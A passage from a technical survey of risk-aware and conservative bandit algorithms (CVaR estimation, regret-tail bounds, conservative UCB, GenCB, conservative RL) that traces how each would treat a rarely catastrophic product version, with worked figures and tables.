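*Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2019) studies this problem when the possible size of the losses is unknown. It allows heavy-tailed losses, where extreme values are far more likely than under a normal distribution. A few extreme losses can make an ordinary estimate of CVaR very inaccurate, so the paper's estimator clips every loss to the range from −b to b, where b = nʳ, n is the number of plays and r is a constant between 0 and 1/2. It then averages the worst fraction q of the clipped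 losses. Clipping affects fewer observations as n grows. The algorithm plays all the remaining arms equally, drops the one with the worst estimate, and repeats until one arm remains.

Theoretical guarantees are weaker without prior knowledge. For CVaR, the probability of picking the wrong arm after T plays shrinks like exp(−γT^(1−2r)), for some constant γ, whereas an algorithm given suitable bounds achieves exp(−γT). The guarantee also holds only after a number of plays that depends on the unknown tails. In a simulation with ten arms, five of them heavy-tailed, and q = 5%, the two approaches performed almost identically. *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses heavy tails for a whole family of risk measures at once.

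Clipping suits problems where large losses are fairly common and the most extreme ones mainly add noise. B's only flaw is its extreme loss. With r = 0.4 and rewards in dollars, b is $100 after 100,000 tasks, so the estimator clips a $50,000 loss to $100 and estimates B's CVaR as $1.08, which is still higher than A's. The estimates would typically rank A first only after about 5.6 million tasks on B and about 56 catastrophes.

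Ahmadipour and Garivier fix the probability of error instead of the length of the trial, and use EVaR, the much stricter measure defined by a limit on relative entropy. Their algorithm estimates each arm's distribution, divides plays among the arms in the way that would be most informative if the estimates were right, and stops once it can identify the best arm with failure probability δ. For rewards in a known range, they prove that the expected number of plays is asymptotically the lowest possible.

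Under EVaR at 5%, B beats A only if its catastrophe probability is extremely small. No feasible number of tasks without a catastrophe could show that B is better, but a single catastrophe would show that it is worse. If A's reward is already known, an algorithm that has to be right 95% of the time therefore has little choice but to keep running B until it destroys someone's data. A stricter risk measure makes the final choice safer but doesn't protect customers during the trial.

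A company can also use CVaR as a limit and maximise the plain average among the arms that meet it. If the CVaR at 5% has to be at least $0, both A and safer B pass, and safer B is chosen for its higher average of $1.05. If the limit is $0.50, only A passes. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) adapts Thompson sampling to this problem, but its analysis assumes normally distributed rewards, which rules out arms like B.

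Algorithms for this version of the problem can also warn the user when no arm seems to meet the limit. This is an improvement, because an algorithm that only maximises CVaR always selects an arm, even if every arm is dangerous. But the warning comes only after the losses have occurred, because these algorithms treat an arm as acceptable until the data rule that out.

### How often a good algorithm has to play the worse arm

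It is natural to ask whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid all this. Baudry and colleagues prove a limit on what any algorithm can do, provided that it performs well on every problem in a given class (its CVaR regret has to grow more slowly than any power of T). For large T, such an algorithm plays a worse arm at least about

ln T / 𝒦

times on average. Here 𝒦 is the smallest relative entropy between the arm's true distribution and any distribution in the class that would make it at least as good as the best arm. It measures how quickly the arm's rewards rule out the possibility that the arm is acceptable after all. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses the same quantity to analyse planning by tree search.

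Suppose the algorithm knows that B's reward is either $1.10 or −$50,000. Let p be B's true catastrophe rate and p′ the rate at which B would equal A. Then

𝒦 ≈ p × (ln(p/p′) − 1 + p′/p).

Each task on B causes p catastrophes on average, so multiplying the number of plays by p gives

expected catastrophes ≥ about ln T / (ln(p/p′) − 1 + p′/p).

For T = 100 million, ln T is 18.4. For a risk-neutral algorithm, p′ is 1 in 500,000, so p/p′ is 5 and the denominator is 0.81, which gives about 23 catastrophes. At q = 5%, p′ is 1 in 10 million, so p/p′ is 100 and the denominator is 3.62, which gives about 5 catastrophes.

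| q | Rate at which B equals A (p′) | Tasks on B | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 1 in 500,000 | 2.3 million | 23 |
| 5% | 1 in 10 million | 510,000 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 1 in 50 million | 350,000 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500 million | 245,000 | 2.5 |

Using CVaR reduces the number of catastrophes needed to reject B, because B fails a stricter standard more easily. That number depends on q only through a logarithm, so the benefit of lowering q fades quickly. Reducing it to one catastrophe would require a q of about 1 in 54 million, equivalent to pricing each loss at $2.7 trillion.

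The formula also implies that a less dangerous arm can cause more catastrophes during learning, because their number depends on the ratio p/p′ and not on p itself. At q = 5%, the figure for safer B is about 13, because an algorithm needs about 26 times as many tasks to tell that this arm falls short.

The bound is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the number of catastrophes grows as T becomes very large. It is not a strict minimum at 100 million tasks. M-CVTS meets the bound in the long run, but its expected number of catastrophes after 100 million tasks was only about 0.18.

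An algorithm that never played B would cause no catastrophes, but it would perform poorly on some problems in the class. If B were perfectly safe, for example, the algorithm would lose ten cents a task, or $10 million over the experiment. By comparison, five catastrophes at the implicit CVaR penalty of $1 million each would cost $5 million. Some exploration of B is therefore reasonable if the company can fully compensate for the loss, but the comparison is meaningless if the loss is irreparable.

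It takes far longer to show that an arm is acceptable than to reject it. A company would need about 30 million tasks without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that B matches A on CVaR at 5%, 20 times as many as for the plain average. B as described would cause about 300 catastrophes over that many tasks.

The next table shows the results for 100 million tasks at q = 5%. A company that used B throughout would expect 1,000 catastrophes. The figures are averages over many runs, and a single run can be much worse.

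| Algorithm | What the company supplies | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR-UCB | Range of rewards | About 1,000 |
| MaRaB | Range of rewards | About 900 |
| Bernstein-UCB | Range of rewards | About 480 |
| B-CVTS | Highest possible reward | A little over 2 |
| M-CVTS | Every possible reward, including the loss | About 0.2 |
| MaRaB | Range of rewards and A's past record | Almost none |

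All of these algorithms aim to settle on an arm with a good CVaR, so their final choice is risk-averse. Most still explore the dangerous arm, and some explore it more because its losses are so large. M-CVTS and the second version of MaRaB largely avoid B, but for reasons other than CVaR. M-CVTS would also limit its use of B if it maximised the plain average, because the company has specified that B might lose $50,000. This version of MaRaB limits its use of B because A has a long record and B does not.

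## When the algorithm itself settles on the wrong arm

A company usually runs an experiment once, whereas expected regret is an average over many possible runs. An algorithm that loses about $50,000 in every run has the same expected regret as one that loses nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and $5 million in the remaining one. CVaR regret does not distinguish them either, because it is also normally averaged over runs.

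A bad run and a bad outcome can each occur without the other. If safer B is available but the algorithm settles on A, the company gives up five cents a task for the whole experiment, and nobody loses data. If the algorithm uses safer B throughout, its regret is zero, but over 100 million tasks about 100 customers lose their data.

### A low average with a heavy tail

On a problem with a fixed gap between the arms, the lowest expected regret that an algorithm can reliably achieve grows with ln T. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms that reach this minimum, including versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. For normally distributed rewards and many other continuous ones, they prove that

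P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a fixed fraction of T. (The approximation concerns the power of x and ignores slower-growing factors.) A run that is ten times worse is therefore only about ten times rarer.

If the average regret is about ln T, the chance of a regret proportional to T can be at most about (ln T)/T, or the average would be higher. For algorithms tuned for the lowest average regret, the chance is close to this limit. As a result, the average of the squared regret grows almost as fast as T, and minimising average regret does not protect a company that particularly dislikes large losses.

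An algorithm usually settles on the wrong arm because the best arm's first few rewards are poor. It then rates the best arm below a worse one and rarely plays it again, so the mistake goes uncorrected for a long time. About ln T unusually poor rewards are enough to produce a regret proportional to T. The probability of such a streak shrinks exponentially with its length, so for a streak of about ln T rewards it is roughly a power of 1/T.

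The algorithm is much less likely to overrate the worse arm in the long run. It keeps playing that arm and seeing new rewards, so the good luck would have to last for a number of plays proportional to T to sustain the error. Fan and Glynn confirm that in runs with large regret, the worse arms' observed averages are close to their true values.

UCB can abandon a good arm, such as safer B, after a single catastrophe. If safer B causes one catastrophe in its first n tasks, its observed average is about $1.10 − $50,000/n, which is below A's $1.00 unless n is at least 500,000. By then, UCB's margin has shrunk to less than a cent. A catastrophe in roughly the first 460,000 tasks therefore makes UCB drop safer B for the rest of the experiment, and an early cluster of two or more can have the same effect later on. Over 100 million tasks, UCB abandons safer B in a little under half of runs, with about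 $5 million in regret each time.

### When the assumed noise is slightly wrong

That probability is far higher than the 1/x rule would give, because UCB's margin is set for a noise width of about $1, while the sub-Gaussian width of safer B is about $9,500.

Much smaller errors also matter. Suppose an algorithm is tuned for normally distributed rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². Fan and Glynn show that the tail becomes

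P(regret > x) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

If the true variance is 50% larger than assumed, the exponent is −2/3 and expected regret grows not as ln T but almost as fast as T^(1/3), or faster. If the true variance is four times the assumed value, the growth is close to T^(3/4). In simulations with two arms whose averages differed by 0.1, the measured exponents approached the predicted values.

Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect, even when the algorithm assumes the correct variance. In one of Fan and Glynn's models, each reward from an arm partly depends on the previous one. With a correlation of 0.3, the exponent is about −0.54 at best. An AI product could easily have correlated rewards, since a faulty update or an outage affects many tasks in a row.

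### Paying for a lighter tail

The simplest remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn multiply the exploration term in UCB by 1 + b, for some b > 0, which makes the tail of the regret distribution fall at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b). Expected regret rises by the same factor. With b = 1, expected regret doubles, but the chance of a regret proportional to T falls from about 1/T to about 1/T². This trade is worthwhile if the worse arm is only a little worse. The extra exploration also helps if the noise is underestimated. With b = 1, expected regret still grows only with ln T if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

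An algorithm has to give up logarithmic regret to get a much lighter tail. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) proves that no algorithm with expected regret of order ln T on every fixed problem can make the chance of a disastrous run fall faster than some power of 1/T. Another common standard requires expected regret of about √T on the hardest problem for each T. An algorithm can meet that standard with a chance of disaster as small as exp(−c√T), where c is a positive constant.

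Their later paper, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), works out the full trade-off between expected regret and the chance of a large regret. Let T be the length of the experiment, and let expected regret on a fixed problem grow like T^s, for some s between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable chance of a regret above x is about exp(−T^s) if the algorithm is given T in advance. Otherwise it is about exp(−x^s), which is larger for any x below T. A company that fixes the length of its experiment beforehand can therefore reduce the chance of a large regret without raising its average regret.

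The method changes the margin in an algorithm called successive elimination, which plays every remaining arm equally often. It drops an arm once that arm's average plus its margin is below another arm's average minus its margin. The usual margin after n plays is proportional to √(ln T / n). For K arms and s = 1/2, the new one is the smaller of

η₁ × √(T ln T / K) / n and η₂ × √(√T × ln T / n),

where the designer sets the constants η₁ and η₂. The second expression applies at first and is much wider than the usual margin, so a few unlucky rewards can't eliminate a good arm. The first expression takes over later and shrinks like 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n, which stops the algorithm from spending too long on a bad arm.

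An intermediate option is to force a minimum amount of exploration. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) does this with an algorithm called EL-F, which plays any arm that has had fewer than g(t) plays by round t, where g grows slightly faster than ln t. EL-F can be run without knowing the scale of the rewards. The table compares the options, with c again a positive constant that depends on the problem and the method.

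| Method | Order of expected regret on a fixed problem | Chance of regret proportional to T |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the lowest average | ln T | About 1/T |
| Exploration multiplied by 1 + b | (1 + b) ln T | About 1/T^(1+b) |
| EL-F with g(t) = (ln t)² | (ln T)² | exp(−c(ln T)²) |
| New elimination margin, s = 1/2 | √T × ln T | exp(−c√T) |

Gupta and colleagues tested EL-F on six problems, with 1,024 runs of 10,000 rounds each. More forced exploration made high-regret runs rarer on the harder problems but increased regret on the easy ones.

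### More general rewards

The exact 1/x result covers families of distributions described by a single number, such as normal distributions with a known variance. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much broader classes, including all reward distributions over a known range and some heavy-tailed ones. They study a form of UCB that achieves the lowest expected regret for the class. The chance that it plays the second-best arm more than x times falls at least as fast as 1/x, again ignoring slower-growing factors. They leave Thompson sampling for later work.

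When the rewards come from a known, finite list, as they do for A and B, Panda and Agrawal find the exact exponent. The chance behaves like x^(−κ), with

κ = the minimum over ν of D(ν, best arm) / 𝒦(ν, μ₂).

Here μ₂ is the average of the second-best arm, and ν ranges over distributions on the list whose average is below μ₂. D is relative entropy, which measures how unlikely the best arm is to produce misleading data that look like ν. As in the bound on plays of a worse arm, 𝒦 measures how quickly such data rule out an average of at least μ₂. The exponent κ is close to 1 when D and 𝒦 are nearly equal for some ν.

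For safer B against A, κ is ln(1,000,000)/ln(500,000), or about 1.05. Safer B's catastrophe rate is 1 in 1,000,000, and it would only equal A if that rate were 1 in 500,000. Suppose the company already knows that A always earns $1.00, and safer B destroys data on its first task, which has a 1 in a million chance of happening. With an exploration term of ln t, this form of UCB then avoids safer B until about round 500,000. Doubling the exploration term is a simple and effective correction, because it brings the next try forward to about round 700.

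With the original B, the best arm is A, which never gives an unlucky reward. No data from A could look as if they came from a distribution with a lower average, so κ is infinite and the tail is lighter than any power of 1/x. In the long run, this form of UCB has almost no chance of settling on B.

### When the mistake comes from good luck

The chance of seeing no catastrophe from B shrinks exponentially with the number of tasks, as Fan and Glynn's argument about overrated arms requires, but it takes a million tasks to fall to 1 in 22,000. In a short experiment, B usually produces no catastrophe, though the theory treats such a run as a rare streak of good luck.

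Gupta and colleagues describe the reverse of this problem. One arm usually returns 0 but occasionally returns enough to average 2, while the other always returns 1. A version of UCB that uses only rewards it has observed will probably get 0 on its first try of the better arm and never try it again. Forced exploration fixes this, because the algorithm eventually finds the large reward and each extra try loses at most 1 on average.

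With B, the hidden outcome is a loss, so every extra try puts a customer's data at risk.

Successive elimination shows both the benefit and the drawback of exploring more. Suppose an experiment has 100 million tasks, rewards are in dollars, and the ordinary margin is √(2 ln T / n). If no catastrophe occurs first, the algorithm drops A after about 14,700 tasks on each version. This happens in 86% of runs, and B then gets all the remaining tasks, so the average across all runs is about 860 catastrophes per run.

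With the wider margin, and both constants set to 1, the algorithm can't drop A until each version has had about 607,000 tasks. It wrongly drops A in only about 1 run in 400, and the average number of catastrophes falls to between four and five. Even so, the typical run reaches the right answer only after B has destroyed two customers' data, because one catastrophe usually isn't enough to overcome the margin.

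These figures come from B's actual probabilities. With B's noise width of about $10,400, the theoretical guarantee of Simchi-Levi and colleagues gives an upper limit greater than 1 on the chance of a bad run, so it is no help here.

Once an algorithm explores enough to identify B reliably, further exploration mostly adds harm. Over 100 million tasks, the earlier bound gave about 2.3 million tasks on B and 23 catastrophes for a risk-neutral algorithm. Fan and Glynn's remedy with b = 1 would double both figures. The extra exploration would cause 23 more catastrophes with almost no benefit, because the algorithm was never at risk of abandoning A after bad luck.

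The effect of extra exploration also depends on its timing. Before B's first catastrophe, B looks better, so a wider UCB margin sends more tasks to A. In an experiment of 50,000 tasks, doubling the exploration term moves only about 1,000 tasks from B to A and barely changes the chance of a catastrophe. Once B's average has fallen below A's, the wider margin sends more tasks back to B.

EL-F has the same difficulty. Besides forced exploration, it can estimate each arm's reward optimistically by reweighting the rewards seen so far, within a set radius. Gupta and colleagues prove that this never increases regret when the worse of two arms always gives the same reward. But in the running example the constant arm is the better one, so by the same reasoning the optimism can only increase the number of tasks sent to B. With a radius of zero, EL-F stops favouring B after the first catastrophe in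 about 99% of runs. With the recommended radius of 3, it takes four or more catastrophes to stop favouring B in about half of all runs.

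## Conservative bandits: keeping total reward close to the current product's

A company that tests a new version of a product usually has an old one that works. Conservative bandit algorithms look for the arm with the best average reward, but must never let the experiment's total reward fall far behind what the current product would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem through a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to optimise the content of its website. Zonlex needs cash to operate and can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, but an ordinary bandit algorithm explores most heavily at the start.

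### The constraint and the budget

Let μ0 be the average reward of the baseline (the current product) and a_s the arm played in round s. Wu and colleagues require that in every round t

μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ0 × t,

where α is the allowed shortfall, 10% for Zonlex. The left side adds up the average rewards of the arms played, not the rewards received, so a run of bad luck does not break the constraint.

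The budget is the left side of the constraint minus the right, so the constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative. Each round on the baseline adds αμ0 to the budget, and a round on an arm whose average reward is below (1 − α)μ0 reduces it.

If Version A is the baseline and α is 10%, each task on A adds 10 cents to the budget and each task on B removes 30 cents, since B's true average is $0.60 and the constraint requires $0.90. An algorithm can therefore run one task on B for every three on A indefinitely without violating the constraint. Over 100 million tasks, that is 25 million tasks on B and about 250 catastrophes. An algorithm may use B less often, but the constraint does not require it to.

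### BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB

The crudest way to meet the constraint is to earn enough reward from the current product before trying anything else. If Zonlex plans five years ahead and no arm can give a negative reward, it could run its current website for four and a half years and then choose any arm for the last six months.

BudgetFirst, the simpler of the two algorithms that Wu and colleagues analyse, shortens the wait by using UCB's regret guarantee. It plays the baseline for about R/(αμ0) rounds, where R is an upper limit on UCB's regret over the whole experiment, then runs UCB without further checks. For 100 million tasks, with noise of width $1 and a failure probability δ of 5%, R is about $24,000 if we ignore constant factors, so A would get the first 240,000 tasks. Both R and the wait grow with the square root of T.

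Conservative UCB alternates between saving and exploring. In each round t it does the following:

1. For the baseline, set the upper and lower confidence bounds to μ0, which the company knows from long use.
2. For every other arm, compute the average reward so far and a margin of √(ψ(n)/n), where n is the number of times that arm has been played and ψ(n) = 2 ln(Kn³/δ) for K alternative arms. The upper bound is the average plus the margin. The lower bound is the average minus the margin, or zero if that is higher.
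3. Pick the arm with the highest upper bound as the candidate, as UCB would.
4. Work out the smallest budget the company could plausibly have after playing the candidate. To do this, add the current lower bound of the arm played in each past round, add the candidate's lower bound, and subtract (1 − α)μ0t.
5. If the result is at least zero, play the candidate. Otherwise play the baseline.

Step 4 values past rounds at the current lower bounds, so when an arm keeps doing well, the algorithm can use budget it had earlier set aside for that arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds hold, so the true budget is never below the computed one and the constraint holds in every round.

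When the company doesn't know μ0, the algorithm estimates it and uses its upper bound wherever a high baseline would make the constraint harder to meet. This barely changes the regret guarantee. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that this approach can still waste budget when the errors in two estimates are related. Even a candidate identical to the baseline can look unsafe when its lower bound is compared with the baseline's upper bound. In Cheng's simulations with varied past data, directly bounding the difference between the candidate and the baseline cut the share of rounds spent on the baseline from 88% to 19%. Re-evaluating past decisions with newer data cut it to 0.5%.

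### The cost in regret

With high probability, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ0),

where L = ψ(T) grows only with the logarithm of T. The first term is what UCB would incur anyway, and the second is the price of the constraint. BudgetFirst's guarantee multiplies the whole regret by roughly 1/(αμ0), which is much worse in a long experiment.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the constraint makes some regret unavoidable. Provided μ0 is not too close to 0 or 1, any algorithm that meets the constraint in expectation has an expected regret of at least about K/(51αμ0) on some problem, even if the constraint applies only in the final round. Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

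Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharper figure with a simpler argument. Let Δ0 be the gap between the best arm and the baseline. In m rounds of exploration, a good algorithm falls about √(Km) short of the best arm. But the constraint sets a target that is αμ0 + Δ0 below the best arm in each round, so the budget needed is at most the peak of

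√(Km) − (αμ0 + Δ0)m,

which is K/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)) however long the experiment lasts. Each baseline round earns αμ0 of that budget and costs Δ0 in regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the price of the constraint is

KΔ0 / (αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

Yang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The argument also shows that BudgetFirst's wait need not grow with T, because the original analysis overstated the budget the algorithm requires. If the baseline is the best arm, as A is, caution adds no regret.

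The guarantee is weaker when the rewards follow no fixed distribution and an adversary may choose them. In this case, Wu and colleagues explore only when a reward of zero would still leave the total high enough. Their guarantee has an extra term of order KL²/(αμ0)², and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), Müller and colleagues report keeping the expected shortfall against the baseline constant in the adversarial case, but only if the baseline plays every action with some probability, so a company would already have to be sending some of its tasks to B.

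In simulations, Wu and colleagues used a baseline with an average reward of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. They first varied α in runs of 10,000 rounds, then fixed it at 10% and varied the number of rounds, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as plain UCB, and not knowing μ0 made little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that meets the constraint only at the end, had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. The constraint is fairly easy to meet in this setup. When α is 10%, a round on the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget and a round on a worse arm removes 0.05, so one baseline round offsets one round on a worse arm.

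### Tasks that differ from one another

In most products, the best action may depend on the user's request. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of features and assumes that its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The algorithm can then apply what it learns from one action to similar ones. This algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of plausible weights. It plays the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights in the set, and otherwise follows the baseline.

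CLUCB follows the baseline only a limited number of times, so the reward it loses to the constraint does not grow with T. The simulation had 100 arms, used the tenth best as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the version without the safety check broke it in a substantial share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. It states the problem in costs, which must lie between 0 and 1, instead of rewards.

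### Version B and the noise assumption

Wu and colleagues assume that every arm's average lies between 0 and 1 and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with width 1. B's average of $0.60 meets the first condition, but its noise width of about $10,400 violates the second.

Suppose the company overlooks this and runs Conservative UCB with a width of $1, α = 10% and δ = 5%. The first nine tasks go to A, which earns 90 cents of budget, and the tenth goes to B. The algorithm allows this because it assumes that B's average is at least zero, so one task on B can use at most 90 cents. As B keeps returning $1.10, its lower bound rises and its tasks use less of the budget. After about 850 tasks, 500 of them on A, the budget no longer limits the use of B. From then on the algorithm behaves like plain UCB, which drops B only after a catastrophe.

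The algorithm violates the true constraint long before that. In a run without an early catastrophe, the expected total drops below 90% of A's after about 575 tasks and is about 60% of A's by task 100,000. The guarantee should fail in at most 5% of runs, but it fails in more than 99%.

Using the correct width restores the guarantee but increases the regret bound. The margin in step 2 grows in proportion to the width σ, so the extra regret term becomes KLσ²/(αμ0). The bound of Kazerouni and colleagues contains the squared width explicitly. For 100 million tasks, L is about 117, and the term rises from about $1,170 to about $126 billion. The company would earn only $100 million by using A throughout, so the regret bound is too large to be useful.

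With the correct width, B's lower bound stays at zero until B has had more than 40 billion tasks, so the algorithm must run nine tasks on A before each task on B. B's upper bound stays far above $1.00, so B is always the candidate. The algorithm therefore sends one task in ten to B for the entire experiment, which causes about 100 catastrophes. The expected total reward is 96% of A's, and the constraint holds throughout.

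So the company gets about one catastrophe with the wrong width, when the guarantee is false, and about 100 with the right width, when it is true. Under the right width, α simply sets B's share of the traffic:

| α | Tasks on A for each task on B | Tasks on B out of 100 million | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 million | 10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100,000 | 1 |
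| 0.01% | 9,999 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

Wu and colleagues mention that internet companies usually test a new version on a small percentage of their traffic. With B's true noise, Conservative UCB in effect runs such a test indefinitely.

The algorithm also relies on the assumption that no average is below zero, which the company can't check beforehand. If B destroyed data once in 10,000 tasks, its average would be about −$3.90. Each task on B would use $4.80 of budget, as much as 48 tasks on A earn, but the algorithm would still set aside only 90 cents. If one task in ten went to B, the expected total would be about 51% of the total from using only A.

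### Counting the money actually received

A company with bills to pay may care more about the rewards it receives than about the averages of the arms it plays. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2020) apply the constraint to actual rewards and guarantee it with certainty. Their method, GenCB, lets an ordinary bandit algorithm explore only if the total reward so far, plus the worst possible next reward, would still satisfy the constraint. This check doesn't use a confidence bound, so the guarantee has no failure probability δ.

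Du and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so they take the worst possible result to be zero. With that worst case, B again gets its first task after nine on A. If B then runs until a catastrophe on about task 100,000, the company has received about $60,000, but the constraint requires $90,000.

To restore the certainty, the company has to enter the real worst case, −$50,000. Each task on A adds 10 cents to the budget, so it takes about 500,000 tasks to cover one such loss. GenCB then starts using B, and each harmless task on B adds another 20 cents. When B eventually destroys a customer's data, the loss takes $50,000 out of the budget, and GenCB has to use A to rebuild it.

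GenCB uses the bandit algorithm inside it to choose among new versions, and Du and colleagues assume that at least one new version beats the baseline. If B is the only new version, GenCB returns to B every time the reserve is full. In the long run, B gets about a quarter of the tasks. Over 100 million tasks, this causes about 250 catastrophes, even though the company has always received at least 90% of what A would have earned.

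A company can also fund the reserve itself at the start. Cheng includes such a sum in the constraint and notes that it permits a larger deficit without adding statistical confidence. A reserve of about $50,000 would let GenCB try B on the first task, but the risk to the customer would be the same. Cheng's guarantee is also about averages, and the experiments do not test cases where the assumed noise is wrong.

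Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, aim to protect the expected total reward and find that earlier algorithms play the baseline far too often. One reason is that those algorithms add up a separate lower bound for every past round, which is too pessimistic. Garcelon and colleagues instead add up the rewards received and subtract one allowance for luck, which grows with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds. When the candidate arm fails the safety check, their algorithm also plays the most promising arm that passes, rather than going straight to the baseline as before.

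They tested this on 70 random problems with ten arms and α = 5%, and reported the one on which their method had the smallest advantage. The new budget estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of arm by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. In a test using real joke ratings, regret fell to less than half of CLUCB's. They also consider a manager who checks the total reward only every so often. The longer the gap between checks, the less regret the constraint adds, but if the checks can come at any time, the algorithm has to meet the constraint in every round.

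This attempt to be less cautious makes the algorithm more cautious about B. With a width of $10,400, the allowance for luck is about $30,000 after a single task on B, and covering it takes about 300,000 tasks on A. Over 100 million tasks, the algorithm uses B for only about 19,000, with about an 18% chance of any catastrophe. The basic version of the new estimate has no floor at zero for past rounds, so a wide margin now counts against B. The version for occasional checks restores the floor.

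### Actions with lasting effects

In all these models, a bad round does not change how well the baseline performs afterwards. This assumption can fail in reinforcement learning, where each action can change the situation in which the next one is taken. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that an action can look safe on its own and still lead to a situation where even the baseline does badly, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget.

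Here, too, no algorithm can guarantee a constraint on actual rewards, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run. The paper therefore constrains the expected reward of the policies chosen so far. Its algorithm, CUCRL2, estimates how the environment responds to actions and, before trying a new policy, checks a pessimistic forecast of the total against the constraint. In a simulated stock-control problem with 70,000 steps and 100 runs, CUCRL2 always met the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it for much of the early period.

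The proof requires the environment to be ergodic, meaning roughly that the agent can get from any situation to any other whatever policy it follows. An empty shelf qualifies because the manager can restock it. A deleted database qualifies only if there is a backup, and the time needed to restore it affects the guarantee, which depends on the longest expected time to get from one situation to another. Even in an ergodic environment, the number of steps the agent spends on the baseline can grow with the square root of T, whereas in the simpler models it grows no faster than the logarithm of T.

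If the environment resets after every episode, the problem is much closer to a bandit. The environment resets for an agent that starts each task in a fresh copy of a system, but not for one working on a customer's live database. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) estimates a new policy's value without modeling the environment, by giving more weight to past episodes that resemble what the policy would do. The lowest possible reward is again zero, and reweighting cannot reveal a catastrophe that no past episode contains.

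### Whose losses the budget covers

The constraint protects the company's total expected revenue. Like a risk-neutral total, it pools all customers, so 500,000 tasks done well for other people can offset one person's lost data. In the contextual versions, profits on simple requests can likewise cover losses on dangerous ones. A customer whose task goes to B faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing data regardless of the company's budget. Some papers, such as *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), apply the constraint to each round separately, so gains from earlier rounds can't offset losses in later ones.

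Pooling is reasonable when each loss is small and someone can fix it. Suppose a new version earns $1.10 if the customer accepts its work and nothing otherwise, and a dissatisfied customer can have A redo the task. The reward's noise width is at most $0.55, so Conservative UCB's usual margin is more than wide enough.

If customers accept 95% of the new version's work, it averages about $1.05 per task. In a typical run, the algorithm gives A about 770 tasks before the budget stops limiting its choices. Using A for those tasks costs the company about $35, and each later task earns 4.5 cents more than it would with A. If customers accept only half of the new version's work, the algorithm drops it after about 185 tasks and a loss of about $83, spacing those tasks out so that the expected total never falls below 90% of A's. This is a cheap and dependable safeguard for a manager like Zonlex's, who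 is choosing what to put on a web page.

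## Limits that must hold at every round

Some algorithms apply a limit to each round separately rather than to the running total. How well this protects customers depends on what the limit restricts. Version B immediately violates some of these limits, but it can satisfy another in every round and still destroy a thousand customers' data.

### Four kinds of limit

In "bandits with knapsacks", the limit applies to a total. Each arm uses a random amount of some resource, and the algorithm tries to earn as much as possible before the resource runs out. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, note that the actions allowed in a round then depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If the company allows ten data losses in all, B can cause all ten in its first million or so tasks.

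A stage-wise baseline constraint applies to each round. The average reward of the chosen arm has to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. An expected-harm constraint uses a separate measure of harm, such as side effects or lost data, and keeps the chosen arm's average harm at or below a limit τ. Both of these concern averages, whereas a realised-harm constraint concerns what actually happens in the round:

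P(harm in this round ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a limit on value at risk, and it has the same weakness, because the harm may exceed τ by any amount in a fraction δ of cases.

The table shows how much an algorithm could use B over 100 million tasks if it knew B's true probabilities. For limits on averages, the amount depends on whether the limit applies to the version that gets the task or to a random draw between A and B.

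| Limit | Tasks on B if the limit applies to the version used | Tasks on B if it applies to a random draw | Expected catastrophes with a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten data losses in total | About 1 million | About 1 million | 10 |
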